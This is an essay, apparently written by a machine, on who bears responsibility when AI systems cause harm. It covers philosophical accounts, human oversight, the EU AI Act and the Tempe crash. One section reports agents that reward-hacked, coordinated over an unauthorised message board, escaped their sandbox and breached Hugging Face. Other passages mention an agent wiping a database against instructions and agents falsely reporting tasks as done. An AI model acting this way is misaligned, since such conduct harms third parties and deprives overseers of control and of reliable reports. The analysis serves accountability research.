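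Tracing bases responsibility for a harm on an earlier choice that the person could control and whose risk they could foresee. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he reaches a bend, but he is still to blame for the crash because he could have left the car at the pub and he knew the risk of driving drunk. Likewise, the people at a company may be unable to control or foresee what its chatbot tells a particular customer, but their responsibility can be traced to the decision to release it if they could foresee the risk.

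Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a harm. Manuel Vargas raised the problem in 2005 with the case of Jeff, who makes himself into a jerk at 15 because jerks seem to do well with girls. Years later, as a manager, he sacks people cruelly, which he could hardly have predicted at 15. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that it was enough that Jeff could see a jerk would treat some people badly, even if he couldn't foresee the sackings. If they are right, a developer needs to foresee only the kind of harm her system will do, not who will suffer it or when.

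Scale makes the kind of harm much easier to foresee. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 questions about medicines and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{100{,}000},$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 3 in 100,000. So the test gives her good evidence that the rate is no higher than that, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If the chatbot then answers a million questions a day, it could give 30 dangerous answers a day. She can't say which patients will get them, but she can do this sum before the release.

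*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. If they fail to foresee a harm, philosophers disagree about whether their ignorance excuses them, as *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is culpable only if it resulted from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks someone can be to blame without ever realising that she was acting wrongly, if her ignorance came from the beliefs and dispositions that make her who she is. An executive who cancels a safety test because she fears the result, knowing that this is wrong, is to blame on either view. If it never occurred to her to run a test, Zimmerman would excuse her, but Sher might not.

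It is getting harder to plead ignorance of AI's general risks. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, lists some well-known ones: chatbots make things up, training data contains old prejudices, and systems struggle with situations unlike those they were trained on.

A careful developer is a much harder case for tracing. She compares her chatbot with the websites patients would otherwise consult and finds that it gives fewer dangerous answers. She adds a pharmacist's phone number and pays staff to check a sample of conversations. One patient still follows a bad answer and is badly poisoned. The harm traces back to her decision to release the chatbot, but like the company with the learning lift, she had a good reason to take the risk. Tracing can show that someone is to blame only if the earlier choice was bad, so it can't show that she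 is.

### Supervision and delegation

Sven Nyholm, who described the agency of AI systems as a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise, compares the people in charge of a machine to an adult who sends a child into a shop to steal. The child does most of the work, but the adult bears most of the responsibility. To identify the people in charge, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start and stop it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands roughly how it works. For a car that needs someone to watch the road, the answer to several of these questions is the driver. If the manufacturer monitors the car and changes its software overnight, the answer is increasingly the manufacturer.

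These questions identify the best candidate for responsibility, but that candidate may still have a good excuse. The adult told the child to steal, but nobody told the car to hit a cyclist. Someone may also be named as the supervisor without having the time or information to intervene.

Before *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, its lead author, Zoë Porter, developed an account based on delegation in her doctoral thesis at the University of York. She argues that unforeseen harm is attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine, even though they gave up control and knowledge of what it did. They are also blameworthy if the purpose of delegating didn't justify the risk. Several parties can share this responsibility, such as the developer of the medicines chatbot and a hospital that offers it to patients.

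Porter's account handles the case of the careful developer better than tracing does. The poisoning is attributable to her, but she isn't to blame, because the chatbot's benefits justified the risk. But "attributable" might mean little more than "causally responsible". A vaccine's manufacturer causes its rare side effects, and a wet road can cause a crash. Attribution matters only if it implies something that causation alone doesn't. Perhaps the developer, unlike a road, owes the patient an explanation of why she gave this job to a machine and what risk she accepted on the patient's behalf. If Matthias's critics wanted to find someone to blame, though, a duty to explain is less than they were looking for.

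### Companies that are at fault when no member is

Philip Pettit has argued that a company can be responsible for more than its members are, using the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster as an example. In 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were closed, and the official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

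Philip Pettit and Christian List's theory of group agents helps explain how. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to launch the medicines chatbot. The company's rule is to launch if the tests, the warnings and the support staff are all good enough, and the managers vote on each point separately.

| Manager | Are the tests good enough? | Are the warnings? | Are the support staff? | Her own view of the launch |
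|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Design | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Support | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule requires a launch |

All three managers think the launch is a mistake, but the company goes ahead. If a patient is harmed, each manager can say she voted honestly and lost on the one point that worried her. Pettit would say the company may still be at fault, because it had the evidence to judge the launch and the control to stop it.

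A critic can reply that some member is nearly always at fault in such cases. Any of the three managers could have noticed that nobody wanted the launch, and someone wrote the voting rule that let it go ahead. But the rule may have worked well for years, and a manager who votes by email may never see the other votes. The company could have found the fault by reviewing its decisions, although no single person had the job of reviewing them.

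Another worry is that a company can't suffer, so its punishment falls on other people. For example, a company that has to pay a large fine may lay off its cleaners. This is a good reason to choose the sanction carefully. But a company can also apologise, explain itself and change its voting rule, and sacking one manager would not achieve any of these.

Corporate responsibility is therefore a promising answer to the problem of many hands, but it does not help when the company took all the care it should have. According to the Blog of the APA, the business ethicist Daryl Koehn thinks companies are clearly responsible for consequences that a reasonable person could anticipate. When nobody could have anticipated the harm, she thinks we should judge the company less severely. But she thinks it still has a duty to respond, for example by putting things right quickly, which is a kind of responsibility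 without fault.

### Responsibility without fault

Goetze uses the example of a family dinner to show that people already take responsibility for things they didn't do. When a small child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap, we expect his parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand what it means to be a parent.

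Goetze explains such cases with the idea of moral entanglement. The parents have shaped the child, so it isn't clear where their agency ends and the child's begins. This gives them reasons to do much of what a guilty person ought to do, such as apologising and making amends. These reasons are stronger when the connection is more central to someone's identity, and if they are strong enough, they amount to obligations. A parent therefore has stronger reasons to make amends for a child's behaviour than a citizen has for her government's.

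Goetze argues that software developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. They choose the training data and the reward function and decide when training has succeeded, so their intentions help shape what the system does. Their professional role also puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. If an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers may owe the family an apology and an explanation, and should perhaps give up their military contracts, even if none of them is to blame. Entanglement also lets developers take some credit when a system does good, much as parents are proud of their children. Goetze thinks this is an advantage over strict liability, which has no equivalent of praise.

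Goetze's argument is weakest where it relies on identity. An engineer who sees her work as a vocation will be more entangled with a harmful system than a colleague who only wants the salary, and it seems unfair that the colleague should owe the victims less. Goetze could rely instead on the professional role, which both engineers have. But then the duty seems to come from the job, and it is less clear what entanglement adds.

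Maximilian Kiener asked in 2022 whether people can close a responsibility gap at will. He thinks a person can make herself answerable for an AI system's harm by saying that she takes responsibility for it, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by saying "I consent". She can do so before or after the harm. The victims may then demand an explanation from her, and a duty to explain is easier to take on voluntarily than guilt. Kiener rejects the more ambitious proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, in which a commander accepts blame and punishment in advance.

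However, nobody has to volunteer to take responsibility. If the head of a hospital takes responsibility for its diagnostic program, patients know whom to ask, but if she stays silent, they have no more claim on her than before. A company could also get a junior employee to volunteer, even if that employee knows nothing about the system and can't change it. Kiener's proposal works best when someone already has a duty to volunteer, and moral entanglement might provide one.

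Luciano Floridi's 2016 theory of faultless responsibility assigns responsibility whether or not anyone volunteers to take it. It addresses harm that results from many individually harmless actions, as in the case of the three public agencies that each shortened a man's record. Floridi would first hold every party that contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever it intended, and then let each party show why it should be exempt. If all three agencies know this rule in advance, each has a reason to check what the others do with its records.

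Floridi's proposal might well prevent some errors, but that is a reason to adopt it, not evidence that everyone it covers is responsible. If one agency couldn't have discovered the problem, it is hard to see why it should be held fully responsible until it shows otherwise. The proposal is more convincing as a way of deciding who must repair a harm and improve the system than as an account of who deserves blame.

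### Denials that AI creates a special gap

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people who see a gap think of responsibility too narrowly. We can hold someone responsible by attributing an act to her character, by demanding her reasons or by sanctioning her. If one of these makes no sense after an accident, another may. He thinks we might even hold some machines to account in a limited way, for example by correcting them.

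Tigard shows that a careful developer may still have to answer for what her chatbot did. But Matthias was asking who deserves blame, and he could agree that she owes the patient an explanation. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) makes this distinction clear by arguing that there is no culpability gap but that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

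Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs suspects that the word "responsibility" causes the trouble. He argues that responsibility gaps seem to appear only if we ignore how complicated the situation is and treat the machine as almost an agent. In the first version of Daniel's case, we can say who was careless and that the court owes him a new hearing, and then it may not matter who was "responsible". Using ordinary moral language in this way is good advice for investigating real cases, but it is less helpful when nobody was careless, since it then yields a list of people who did nothing wrong.

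Peter Königs and Dane Leigh Gogoshin ask why a responsibility gap would be bad, and Königs doubts that such gaps are a real problem. Gogoshin asks what holding people responsible is good for, and argues that AI doesn't threaten the things we should care about. If the medicines chatbot poisons fewer people than the websites did, its victims get compensation, and the company corrects its errors, it is hard to say what blame would add.

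Their question is harder to dismiss in medicine than in war, where Sparrow's worry about killings for which nobody is to blame still applies. Even if using autonomous weapons instead of soldiers leads to fewer crimes, the families of the dead can no longer demand that someone take the blame. And if people take less care, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear, the company or the army will eventually have more errors to correct.

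John Danaher, who had warned about a retribution gap, argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He was writing about tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She might wrongly persuade herself that one choice was clearly right. She might ask a colleague to decide, but that only shifts the burden. Or she might decide herself and think about the dead patient for years. Danaher thinks letting a machine choose could reduce the harm to people who would otherwise have to decide, but only if we don't then insist on finding someone to blame.

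Someone still has to tell the machine how to choose. If a committee decides that it should favour younger patients, the committee has made a tragic choice about thousands of people its members may never meet. This may be an improvement, since a rule made calmly in advance is often fairer than an exhausted doctor's decision. But using such a rule moves at least part of the responsibility to the committee rather than removing it. Hospitals and companies would also have an obvious motive to describe ordinary choices as tragic. A ventilator shortage that is a tragedy for the doctor on duty may be the fault of a manager who refused to buy more.

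### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, combined several of these ideas in a 2026 paper in *PNAS*. He argues that courts can allocate responsibility for AI by tracing the human choices behind it, without deciding whether the machine thinks. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of such choices.

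- The objective is what the developer wants the system to optimise, such as accurate predictions or completed tasks.
- Training and alignment include the choice of data, the design of the model and the feedback that shapes its behaviour.
- Deployment covers the intended audience, the permissions and the safeguards.
- The user's instructions include any attempt to manipulate the system.
- Continuing care means watching for failures after the release and responding to them.

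At every layer, an investigator asks who made the decision, whether it caused harm that the person could have foreseen, whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and how responsibility should be divided. Being part of the chain isn't enough to make someone liable. Hilbert doesn't think the answers to these questions yield exact percentages of fault.

He also identifies four obstacles. Several companies may have contributed to one injury, and their contributions may be impossible to separate. The evidence may be inside an opaque system, so he proposes that a company should sometimes have to show that it took adequate care. Changes made after a developer releases a system can make it more dangerous. Lawsuits take years, and the system may affect millions of people in that time.

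*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that human intentions lie behind everything current AI systems do. The chain from people to outcomes may be long, but it would break only if a system replaced its objective with goals that don't derive from any human input, which no existing system can do. People can be responsible for an output nobody intended if their deliberate decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk.

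Whether people are responsible for harm an AI does depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable. An unbroken causal chain also links a mother's choices to her adult son's crimes, and usually she isn't to blame for them. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly we define the category of harm. Almost any developer can foresee that a system will do "some harm", but hardly any could foresee a particular sentence it will produce. A useful category is narrow enough that a developer who had known about it would have known what to do differently. The framework is useful in practice because it directs attention to separate decisions, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the answers can differ from one layer to the next.

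### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

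The dates matter for deciding who could have known what. Most of those below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders link similar activity to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
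| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents; it stops the test and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

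Each agent's objective was to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden code. Outside researchers had written the test, ExploitGym, and OpenAI chose to use it. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. METR says that the agents on the board had usually received an impossible task by accident, and that it isn't always easy to tell whether a task is possible.

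Using unsolved tasks was reasonable, since a test of a new model needs some that older models have failed. Giving the agents no good way to stop is harder to defend. OpenAI had known for a decade that AI systems will cheat to earn a reward, so it could foresee that an agent with an impossible task might cheat. OpenAI thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for solutions, whereas METR thinks they did it mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, since most already had the right code and wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had got it.

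**Training and alignment.** The model mainly responsible for the attack was one that OpenAI had trained but never meant to release. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that certain kinds of cheating had become more common over time. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. OpenAI thinks this began when it trained other agents to work in teams.

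This kind of cheating was foreseeable, but an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was much less so. Whether the people who ran the training are to blame depends on what their monitoring showed them at the time. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its detection methods, so its ability to see the pattern now doesn't mean that anyone overlooked it then.

**Deployment.** The model wasn't on sale, but OpenAI chose the conditions it ran under. It removed some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because the test couldn't measure how well the model hacks if it refused to. That is a good reason to remove refusals, but not to leave out the monitors that read agents' reasoning, since watching an agent doesn't make it less capable. OpenAI already ran these monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test.

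OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It has improved them since July, so the ones it had then might not have done so. Still, the decision not to run any is one of the clearest faults in the case, because the danger was of a familiar kind and OpenAI already had monitors it could have used. Its engineers have a better excuse for the flaws that let the agents through the barrier around them, since OpenAI had tested the barrier and nobody knew about the flaws.

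Hilbert's fourth layer is instructions, and people gave few of them here. There was no customer, and the staff who launched the test only told the agents to solve their tasks. Most of the other instructions came from agents. One agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't damage a real company's systems, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

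So the immediate instruction to attack came from something that most philosophers wouldn't hold responsible. Hilbert can treat the agents' messages as results of the training and the test conditions, and look for responsibility at those layers instead. That seems right, but then the framework can assign no more blame in a case like this than the people at the other layers deserve.

**Continuing care.** By the time the test resumed on 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, use a message board and take over an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI admitted fault in its public summary, which says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, published the same day, says only that they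 "could have".

OpenAI had made some repairs before it restarted the test, so it didn't simply ignore the danger. But it says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, even though a team had seen one in May and responders had found one in June. Each group could say that it lacked some of the information, but the company as a whole had all of it and could have had a rule for passing such warnings on. Its later changes include clearer rules about who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

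There is no responsibility gap for the breach as a whole, because OpenAI as a company had enough control and enough warning to be at fault. Apart from any legal claim, it owed Hugging Face an explanation and whatever repairs were possible. Blame has still not been assigned to particular people: whoever left the monitors off, the team that saw the first signs in May, the on-call staff in June and whoever approved the restart in July. This is the problem of many hands, and more evidence would help, but the outside investigators weren't asked to supply it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the period it was allowed to examine began on 26 June, but that nearly everything it reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and that OpenAI's own investigation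 was outside its remit.

The on-call staff are the easiest to blame, because their advice of 27 June has a date and looks plainly wrong now. If they knew what the team had seen in May, they made a serious mistake. If they had only one alert and no monitor for the agents' plans, much of the blame belongs to the people who decided what the staff could see.

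## What human overseers can control, and how blame falls on them

Companies and governments often respond to worries about an AI system by putting a person in charge of it. For example, a caseworker approves a program's decisions about benefits, or a driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car. If something goes wrong, it is clear whom to ask, but the overseer may have had little chance of preventing the harm. This would be true of OpenAI's on-call staff if a single alert was all the information they had.

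### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They think having a human "in the loop" isn't enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but he may know nothing about the target and have no time to find out.

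One account of meaningful human control starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which a responsible person's way of deciding responds to reasons and is her own. The account then treats the machine as part of the means by which people decide and act. This gives two conditions, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on photographs like those it had learned from, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified enemy vehicles by a feature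 that just happened to appear with them in its training data would fail the tracking condition, even if it did well in tests.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from tracing a harm to an earlier choice, but an organisation has to meet the condition before anything goes wrong.

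The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know that it sometimes mistakes farm tools for rifles, but they assume the commander will allow for this. The commander knows he will have to answer for the attack, but he thinks the weapon is more reliable than it is. Neither meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say such cases contain a responsibility gap. That may be too strong, since the programmers could have warned the commander and he could have asked them. But the example shows that an organisation can have all the knowledge it needs and still lack control.

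A system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, because he wants the military advantage, is in control and to blame. An organisation can also gain control without improving the machine. For example, a city might give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars can't cope with cyclists.

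The tracking condition depends on whose reasons count as relevant, and those reasons can conflict. A passenger may want her car to hurry, while a cyclist wants it to keep its distance. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to the traffic rules that society has adopted over one driver's interpretation of them, but they accept that people can disagree about whose reasons count. An organisation has to decide this before it can test whether a system meets the condition.

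### Checks that an organisation could run

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One of their examples is a program that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews based on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists the applicants who reach it. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The table pairs each property with a check that such an employer could make.

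| Property | A check on the hiring program |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit range of morally significant situations in which it should operate, and stays within it | Record the same answers twice under different lighting and see whether the score changes. Then change the answers and see whether it does |
| People and software represent the task in compatible ways | Ask recruiters what a high score for "willingness to learn" means, and compare their answers with what the software measures |
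| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | Find out whether a recruiter can see the applicants who failed and reinstate one |
| Each action of the software is linked to a person who is aware of her moral responsibility | Choose ten rejections at random, ask who answers for each, and ask that person what mistakes the software tends to make |

The program in the example would probably fail the third check. If recruiters see only the list of applicants who passed, they can't correct a wrongful rejection. The third check also makes up for a weakness in the tracing condition, which a company could meet with one well-informed junior analyst, even if nobody listens to them.

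None of these checks measures whether the overseer catches mistakes. To find out, the organisation can put cases with known answers into her normal workload. Suppose the program gets a fraction $e$ of cases wrong. The overseer corrects a fraction $c$ of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a fraction $w$ of the program's correct decisions. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

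$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w.$$

If the program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the overseer corrects 60% of them, 20 remain. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 errors, for a total of 39. If she overturns 4%, she adds 38, and the total of 58 is higher than the 50 there would have been without her. An organisation that counts only the errors she corrects would not notice that her review had increased the total.

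### Setting limits before an agent acts

Reviewing decisions one at a time doesn't suit an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions a day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent answers her messages and arranges or declines meetings. She would lose most of the time she hoped to save if she approved every action, but she might miss what mattered if she looked only at totals. Suppose the agent declines many meetings with students in one week, each for a sensible reason, such as an earlier appointment. She would never have agreed to that pattern, because supervising students is part of her job.

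They propose that the leader do much of the overseeing before the agent acts, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision back to her. For example, she might write that students take priority over journalists, that unpublished manuscripts stay within the group, and that the agent must ask her before declining the same student twice. After the agent has run for a while, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

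This is a version of the tracking condition for long-term commitments. An agent can respond well to immediate reasons, such as a full diary, and still neglect the commitments the diary is meant to serve.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail, and these help to decide who has to answer for a harm.

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never wrote that students matter | The leader |
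| Translation | She did, but the software can't represent the priority in a form the agent can use | The software's provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the priority in usable form but declines the students anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern | The leader if she didn't look, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

They also think the leader's role requires her to explain herself to a neglected student, even if she did everything properly. Her explanation may show that she isn't to blame. A weakness of Kiener's earlier proposal was that nobody had to volunteer to take responsibility. Basing the duty on a role largely removes that weakness, although someone still has to decide which harms the role covers.

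An agent can break the written limits it is given. Jason Lemkin told his Replit agent not to touch live data, but it wiped the database. Baum and colleagues therefore also want barriers outside the model, such as permissions that make certain actions impossible. They think an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent until people can oversee it.

Inspection can also miss bad actions. If 2% of an agent's actions are bad and the leader reads 50 at random, she has a $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, chance of seeing no bad ones. She would do better to compare how often the agent declined students with how often it declined journalists. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

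They acknowledge that an organisation could write agendas and file inspection reports without controlling anything, which they call oversight theatre. Their account deals with a single person in charge, and they leave deployments with several overseers, or with agents that act jointly, for later work. So it doesn't yet cover cases like the breach of Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents worked together and the overseer was a company.

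### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to

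- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

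Most of Article 14 covers what the provider must make possible. The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. So a company can't comply by appointing someone who isn't allowed to overrule the system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays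 in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

Article 14 requires oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda written beforehand can be part of this oversight, because writing the agenda, running the agent and inspecting the results form a loop that continues throughout the agent's use. They add that, under the agenda, the agent hands over to a person whenever it meets a condition for doing so. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but no court has considered it.

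A regulator can easily check that a stop button works, but it is much harder to check that an overseer remains aware of her own bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with the second kind of requirement. Awareness may not help much anyway, since a person can know that she tends to trust a program too much and still do it.

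### Whether overseers notice when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. Someone may follow advice she could have recognised as bad, or miss a problem because the machine didn't warn her about it. The bias makes oversight especially difficult because a reliable system gives people good reason to stop checking. After a program has been right 200 times, a doctor who checks its 201st answer as carefully as its first will probably find nothing wrong, but if the answer is wrong, that check could catch the error.

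In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got advice without errors. For the other, the researchers added errors to the advice on three cases.

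Doctors given the sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right in about 62% of those cases, nearly 29 percentage points lower than with sound advice. So the doctors often recognized the errors, but far from always. They did worse than the other group even though they had trained in using AI and could disregard the advice.

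The trial doesn't show that doctors would do better without AI, because no group worked without it. It was also small and used written cases, and the AI's advice was wrong in half of them, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It's hard to say how these conditions affected the result. The frequent errors may have made the doctors suspicious, in which case they would catch fewer in normal work. But examining a real patient may give doctors better ways to spot wrong advice.

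In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee governments' algorithms, and compared their expectations with research on what people do. He found that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies give governments a way to justify flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, even though the human rarely changes anything.

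Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. This puts the burden on the agency instead of the caseworker. His evidence predates today's language models, but the Pakistani trial suggests that the basic problem remains. An overseer with time, independent information and the authority to say no might still do well, and an agency could test this by planting errors for the overseer to catch.

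### Officials who can't say who decided

In a democracy, it matters who decides in a government office because the chain of responsibility has to lead to elected representatives. The sociologist Max Weber described an ideal official as someone who carries out lawful orders as if she agreed with them and, in return, takes little blame for the results. This is acceptable only if somebody above her takes the blame.

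A program can break this chain if people treat it as one more official. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments, and both the caseworker and the caseworker's manager say that the program decided. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) calls this an "ethics sink", because responsibility disappears in it. Offices control how officials behave through rewards and penalties, such as promotion or dismissal. These don't work on a program, which has no career, so it can't take an official's place in the chain.

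Schmitz and Bryson blame this problem on decisions about how to design the technology and the office, and argue that AI doesn't have to cause it. They recommend three rules. An office should keep lines of human accountability clear and fair. It should make sure that staff who work with a system can verify that it is working properly. It should use AI only where this doesn't weaken the office's democratic legitimacy or its ability to look after the public in the long run.

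The last rule is partly about discretion. Some caseworkers are strict and others are lenient, and some may question an instruction they find cruel. An office that replaced many of them with a single system could lose this variety, even if the system made fewer mistakes than the average caseworker.

Schmitz and Bryson are probably right that an ethics sink results from design. Others can hold a manager to account for buying a program that keeps no record of its reasons. But their rule about verification is hard to follow, for the reasons Green gives. Where staff can't tell whether a program is working, clear lines of accountability will only determine which of them is blamed unfairly.

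### The crash in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

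The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

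With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking in response, because it often raised false alarms and Uber didn't want these to make the car brake hard. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled this whenever its own software was driving.

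Vasquez looked down for about a third of the journey, and looked up about a second before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it and had been checking work messages on another device. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

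The investigators also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. The company did little to counter the complacency that sets in when someone watches a machine that nearly always works. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could watch recordings of the drivers but rarely did. The NTSB also faulted Arizona for overseeing such tests too loosely.

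Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

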